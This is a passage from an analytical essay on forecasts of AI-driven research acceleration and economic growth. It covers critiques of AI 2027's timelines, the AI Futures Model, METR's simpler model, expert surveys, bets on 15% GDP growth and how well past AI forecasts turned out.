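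The forecasters calculated the timetable for the last part of the scenario in two stages. They first estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI's help or more compute, and then how much AI would speed them up. The first three columns below give their median estimates, as reported in Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The other columns show how long each step would take if the speed-up rose exponentially during it, with and without an upper limit.

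| Step | People alone | Speed-up from AI | No limit | Limit of 100 times | Limit of 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months | 11 months | 46 months |
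| Total | 117 years | | 10 months | 19 months | 59 months |

Newman mainly objects that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work goes no faster, the speed-up can't exceed 100 times. If 4% goes no faster, the limit is 25 times, and the ten months become almost five years. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these may be much harder to automate than coding.

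He also points out that the estimates build on each other. For example, the 95 years come from a guess about how the last step compares with the step before it. This guess hardly matters if the speed-up has no limit, because doubling the 95 years then adds only two months. If the speed-up is limited to 100 times, doubling them adds 11 months.

*AI 2027*'s forecasters had anticipated the argument from Amdahl's law. They replied that if AI chose much better experiments, research could go more than twice as fast even if each experiment took as long as before. Newman doubts that better choices can make up for every slow activity. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt objected on different grounds, saying that a "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition at least as good as the best people at every part of the job, so no difficult task is left for people to do. He thought a shortage of compute was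 the bottleneck worth arguing about.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepts that he misunderstood the term, though he still finds the highest speed-ups hard to believe. Greenblatt's reply is sound, but it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. If the milestone includes every awkward part of the job, AI may take much longer than 3.4 years of human-equivalent work to reach it.

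### A curve that reaches infinity

A pseudonymous critic examined another part of the forecast, the arrival date of the superhuman coder. One of *AI 2027*'s methods extrapolated the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In many of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it is at the start.

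This makes the forecast oddly insensitive to what AI can do now. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The curve reaches that horizon in 31 months if it starts from one hour and in 41 months if it starts from one second. If every doubling took 4.5 months, starting from one second rather than one hour would add more than four years.

Lifland conceded that the simulation handled this crudely and was probably wrong about very low starting points. He argued that the forecasters had chosen the curve with current horizons in mind, and would have thought such fast growth much less likely if horizons were still measured in seconds. That is reasonable, but it means the curve reflected the forecasters' judgement about the next few years more than a pattern in the data.

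### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates a larger share of coding tasks as its capability grows. The model measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The stage ends with an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of the model estimated how much effective compute an automated coder requires by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

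In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run, which depends on coding labour and experimental compute. In the default settings, the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI gradually replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, until its taste matches that of the best researchers.

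The third stage is the feedback loop. More research effort improves algorithms, which raises effective compute, and this further improves AI's research taste. The model uses an idea-production equation like the one in the section on growth theory, in which each improvement is harder to find than the last. Coding becomes less important because even unlimited coders would have to wait for experiments.

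The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Little of that shift came from new measurements, according to the AI Futures Project's rough breakdown.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
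| Including experimental compute as an input | 1 year |
| Other new parameter estimates | 1 year |

The first change happened mainly because the old model implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, and because it overestimated how much AI would speed up research along the way, partly due to a bug. About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations or the code. The forecasters' personal dates moved less than the model's because they had already allowed for its flaws. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a series of gradual shifts.

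### Whether each doubling gets easier or harder

In the original AI Futures Model, the forecast date for the automated coder depended most on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effort than the last. When Kokotajlo assumed each doubling takes the same effort and kept his other settings, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

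This assumption matters so much partly because nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo estimated three years of human work, while Lifland estimated about 125 years. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes four months, and shows how the two uncertainties compound.

| Time each doubling takes | Until a one-year horizon | Until a 125-year horizon |
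|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 21 months | 31 months |
| The same | 28 months | 56 months |
| 10% more than the last | 38 months | 111 months |

Theory gives a good reason to expect doublings to get easier. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. But neither this argument nor measurements of tasks lasting a few hours can show when the doublings should start to speed up.

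After the automated coder arrives, the most important parameter is how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. With Lifland's original median settings, and without help from better coding or more chips, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

The stages also interact. When one user changed the model so that doublings of the horizon stopped getting easier, the later period between automated coder and superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. Further tests, described in a reply, suggested that this was mostly because the period began later, when chip supply grows more slowly in the model.

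### Replacing the time horizon

New evidence and judgements moved the forecasts again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

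In August the AI Futures Project gave the time horizon less weight and relied mainly on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A simple version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

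| Assumption changed | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 |
| Current uplift is 1.2, not 2 | 33 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, not 2 | 44 |

The threshold that was such a problem before now changes the forecast by only a few months, which is a real improvement. But the forecast now depends on how much AI helps engineers today, and engineers are poor judges of this. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate may still be roughly right, but the starting point will be too high.

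In the August version, AI companies also had to train a new model before they could benefit from better algorithms. This change slowed the later stages somewhat and made the fastest outcomes less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument about the time between generations.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's Thomas Kwa wanted something easier to understand, and in February 2026 published a model with eight. Its central equation is

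dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β has the same meaning as before. In a second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% but never reaches it.

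Kwa cautiously assumed that AI never automates everything, that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another, and that there is no separate bonus for superhuman research taste. Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times today's.

Only two parameters, β and 1/v, move the date much. Kwa uses 1/v for how much effective compute has to grow for AI to automate more of the work, and puts it between 1.5 and 4.2. Moving from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the ratio of automated to human tasks by 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which is about 1,000 at the lower end of the range and 240 million at the upper end. Kwa assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year.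 If that rate stayed constant, moving from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at the lower end and 7.5 years at the upper end.

Neither a high β nor slow automation delays the forecast very far on its own. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is still 2034. According to METR, dates after 2036 require both a high β and slow automation.

The relative importance of labour and compute makes surprisingly little difference to the forecast, because both grow quickly in the model. Kwa's range for α, the exponent on labour, is about 0.1 to 0.35. At 99% automation, each hour of human labour does the work of 100, but that speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6 to 5. Much of the remaining growth comes from chips.

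The forecast depends on two assumptions that Kwa didn't vary. The first is that compute and staff follow a single fixed path, with slower growth after 2029. The second is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is always 1, so a shortage of one never caps progress. Kwa defends the second by arguing that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, and hardly at all in simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034. This is a good defence for the median forecast but a weaker one for the fastest simulations, where labour grows much faster than compute.

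### When several premises must all hold

Sceptics often argue that rapid growth needs many things to go right. Moll and Imas, for example, list five assumptions behind double-digit growth. If each is 70% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so double-digit growth is unlikely even though each assumption is likely.

This result depends heavily on whether the assumptions are independent. If the five either all hold or all fail, the chance that they all hold is 70%. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable, in which case each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but all five now hold 31% of the time. A forecaster can account for this by estimating how likely each assumption is if the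 earlier ones are true, and multiplying the estimates.

Alternative routes also raise the total probability. If a second, independent route to the same outcome has a 20% chance, the total rises from 17% to 33%. Erdil and Besiroglu's route, which needs no intelligence explosion, is only a partial example because it shares several premises with the main argument, so the two would often fail together.

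Dividing an argument into more premises can also lower the answer. Ten premises at 70% each give 3%, even if they only restate the original five in more detail. Sceptical forecasts have premises too, since growth stays near 2% only if AI's abilities stall, firms adopt it slowly, or something else remains scarce. Any one of these might be enough, which gives the sceptic an advantage. But the sceptic still has to show that at least one is likely, and that it would stop rapid growth and not just delay it.

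### Uncertainty about the model itself

Forecasters usually express their uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with randomly chosen parameter values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an early example, which used 10,000 sets of values in Davidson's model. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equations, which are the same in every run.

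Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4%.

A surprise like that should make people doubt the model's equations as well as its parameters. Someone who was 90% sure that the model had the right form, and who saw a 40% chance of such a speed-up if it didn't, should be less than 50% sure of the form after seeing the speed-up. But METR's estimate is very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR says that much of its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

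Lifland and colleagues kept the equations but looked only at simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The date moved later when they also required AI's contribution to have been a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. They now all expect this milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

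Filtering simulations can identify better parameters, but not an explanation missing from all of them. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI's help with AI research compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But nostalgebraist suspects that the faster progress was a single jump from reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more experimental compute is a likely cause, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

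Even if these explanations are right, the wait could still be short. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated the recent pace without further acceleration, and still got a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. Their other simple extrapolations gave dates as late as mid-2028. Anyone who expects a much later date has to believe that the recent pace will fall, or that benchmarks and staff surveys overstate progress towards automating research.

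Naam (2026) makes the second argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, time horizons based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has measured on its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, horizons on real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months if both grew at the same rate, but Naam finds the gap is widening.

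Tadepalli's other objection is to the AI Futures Model's assumption that an AI superhuman at AI research becomes superhuman at nearly everything by doing more of the same research. METR's evidence doesn't address this step. Many people who expect slower progress think the AI would first need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. A parameter for the speed of AI research can't represent that disagreement, so someone could accept the 2027 date for automated research and still expect superintelligence much later.

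The record of *AI 2027* also suggests that the model is missing something. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. Yet METR's estimate, if right, puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. AI may be speeding up research at a lower level of general ability than the forecasters expected, or METR's estimate may be too high.

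Agreement between models is only modest evidence that their form is right. In August, forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kwa's model isn't independent either, because it is a simplification of the AI Futures Model.

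Some forecasters correct for missing factors by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that the later stages would take at least six months, however fast they went in the simulation, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in order. These corrections are guesses, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the model is complete.

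A better check would be to run a model on old data and see whether it predicts what happened next. Kwa considered this but thought it probably wasn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

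## Surveys, bets and the record of past forecasts

The forecasts in the last section depend on a few people's choices of equations and parameters. Surveys collect judgements from more people, and bets show how much money some of them will risk on their views. By late 2026, enough time has also passed to check some older forecasts against what happened.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

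In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey on automated AI research that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom METR calls experts, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times faster. METR asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

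The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may already have expected AI to manage such projects, or a median of eight answers may just be a rough measure. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many participants expected that by 2027 anyway. Their disagreement about acceleration was therefore mostly over whether AI would succeed at long projects.

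At about the same time, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding and gradually becomes able to do research by itself. In the early stages, people still have to check its work and choose the direction. One professor thought humans would eventually become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". Predictions diverged after that point, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

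Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make the compute too valuable to spend on customers. If companies did this, AI research could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy used weaker models. But interviewees pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors, and that holding back a good model is expensive.

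Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share may not reflect the views of AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they chose for having published on the subject and others whom they found through recommendations and personal contacts.

### Why technologists and economists disagree

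In 12 of the 14 published estimates that Cunningham collected, AI adds less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. The other two estimates are 30 points, from GATE, and 18 points, from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Economic models can evidently produce very fast growth when they assume very capable AI.

The 12 low estimates are also less independent than they look. The IMF's estimate for Europe uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's, including his figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks worth automating. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also uses that figure, and economists at the European Central Bank adapted his method.

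All this supports Cunningham's view that the two camps mainly disagree about what AI will be able to do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested that view in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for forecasts of US growth overall and under several scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, by the end of 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

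| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' medians are close, and people disagreed more within groups than between them. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. This fits Coey's explanation, that economists take weak links more seriously, better than Cunningham's.

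The survey also suggests that Amodei and Aschenbrenner are not typical of people who work on AI. The median AI expert expected growth of only 5.3% about 15 to 20 years after AI surpassed people at most tasks. However, nearly half of these experts worked on policy rather than at AI companies. Only 3% of the economists and AI professionals whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the people with the most extreme views may be missing.

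### Whether starting beliefs explain the gap

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) proposes another explanation. Its author, who is sceptical of explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to change many minds, so people stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

The essay's main evidence is a tournament that FRI held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%. FRI shared each group's arguments with the other and offered rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters had moved down to 2.5% and the experts were still at 25%.

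FRI then tried a more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

If two people disagree because they started with different beliefs, they could agree completely about what a piece of evidence means and still remain far apart. Suppose one gives an event a 0.5% chance and the other 18%, and both then see evidence that triples the odds. The first moves to about 1.5% and the second to about 40%.

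METR's pilot found a similar pattern when it asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event and the experts' was above 18%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI progress became three or ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. But one hypothetical result brought the groups almost together about whether AI research would accelerate. Different starting beliefs are therefore a plausible explanation for disagreement about AI's effects on the world, but a much weaker one for disagreement about AI research.

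Even the first part is uncertain, because people asked to suppose the same scenario may imagine different kinds of AI. The experts in METR's pilot generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this. Some apparent disagreement about the economy may therefore be disagreement about AI.

An economist's belief in weak links also rests on models and data that could turn out to be wrong, so it is more than a general attitude. Asking both groups about technologies other than AI, such as how fast output grew after factories in various countries got electricity, could help separate general attitudes from beliefs based on models and data. If general attitudes explain the gap, the groups should disagree about those questions too.

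### The bet on 15% growth

Some people on each side have bet money on their views. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier.

Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 105 within a year, it would have grown by 17% but be only 5% above its old peak. The bet counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

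| Fast-growth side | Stake | Other side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. If none has appeared when the government first publishes figures for the last quarter of 2033, the other side wins. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate. Payments will rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put the money aside, so each side has to trust the other to pay.

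More people may have joined the betting since. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) listed Dwarkesh Patel as betting on fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson as betting against it. It gave Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, so he may have made a second bet of the same size as the first.

At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, so MacAskill could take the bet while thinking he would probably lose. The 20% is only a rough guide to either side's beliefs. If the economy grew explosively, the winners might already be much richer and have less use for the prize, in which case they would need a probability above 20% to make the bet worthwhile.

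The threshold is also very high. The fast-growth side would lose even if output per person grew by 12% a year from 2028 to 2033, which would almost double it. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely, and this would be six straight years of it. Even the 15.4% GDP growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would fall just short of the threshold if the population grew by more than about 0.35% that year.

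Older bets set later deadlines. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043. Caplan thinks he will probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI, but is willing to bet against him on growth as well. He apparently accepts that he may have underestimated AI's abilities, but still doesn't expect explosive growth.

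### How forecasts of AI have turned out

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was also far too low. The best models had reached 94% by September.

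Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was within one percentage point of the result, and the one for RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, was about right. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 points.

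A speed-up in 2026 would explain the difference from Todd's results, because a forecast based on the old trend would have looked accurate for a year and then been too slow. Still, the fastest forecast isn't always the best. Measurable progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, and Todd found that company leaders had also predicted faster progress than occurred.

These records cover dozens of questions over eighteen months, but they provide less evidence than that many unrelated questions would, and may be closer to a single test. Benchmark scores and revenue both depend on how quickly models improve in general, so a forecaster who misjudged that pace would probably get most of the questions wrong in the same direction.

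### What a good record on AI says about science and GDP

A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath's problems, so a good forecast of FrontierMath scores shows that the forecaster understands how fast AI improves where feedback is quick. It doesn't show whether the forecaster can predict how long a clinical trial will take or when a hospital will change its procedures. This record is therefore a reason to trust forecasts about mathematics and software more than forecasts about medicine.

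Revenue is more informative about the economy, since customers must find AI useful enough to pay for. But it is still small relative to GDP. Even if all of the $100 billion came from the United States, it would equal about 0.3% of the country's roughly $30 trillion GDP. Some of this revenue also replaces spending on other software and services. The benefits could be larger than the price, however. If each dollar spent on AI raised output by five dollars, the gain would be about 1.7% of GDP. That would be large for such a new technology, but 15% growth would need about nine times as much in a single year.

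A forecaster can therefore badly misjudge revenue and still be almost right about GDP. If the two companies ended 2026 with twice the revenue that superforecasters expected, the extra $90 billion would equal another 0.3% of US output.

Economists' growth forecasts have been more accurate so far because growth has stayed near its usual rate, averaging 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. This is only weak evidence that economists are better forecasters, because even Anthropic's extreme scenario has almost no visible effect on GDP by mid-2026.

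Karger and colleagues' survey gives a way to estimate how much the sceptics' mistakes about AI should matter. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 12.6%. If their record showed that this was far too low and the scenario were certain, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to 4.0%. To forecast 10%, they would also have to change their minds about how such AI affects the economy, and neither benchmark scores nor the revenue of two companies has tested that belief yet.
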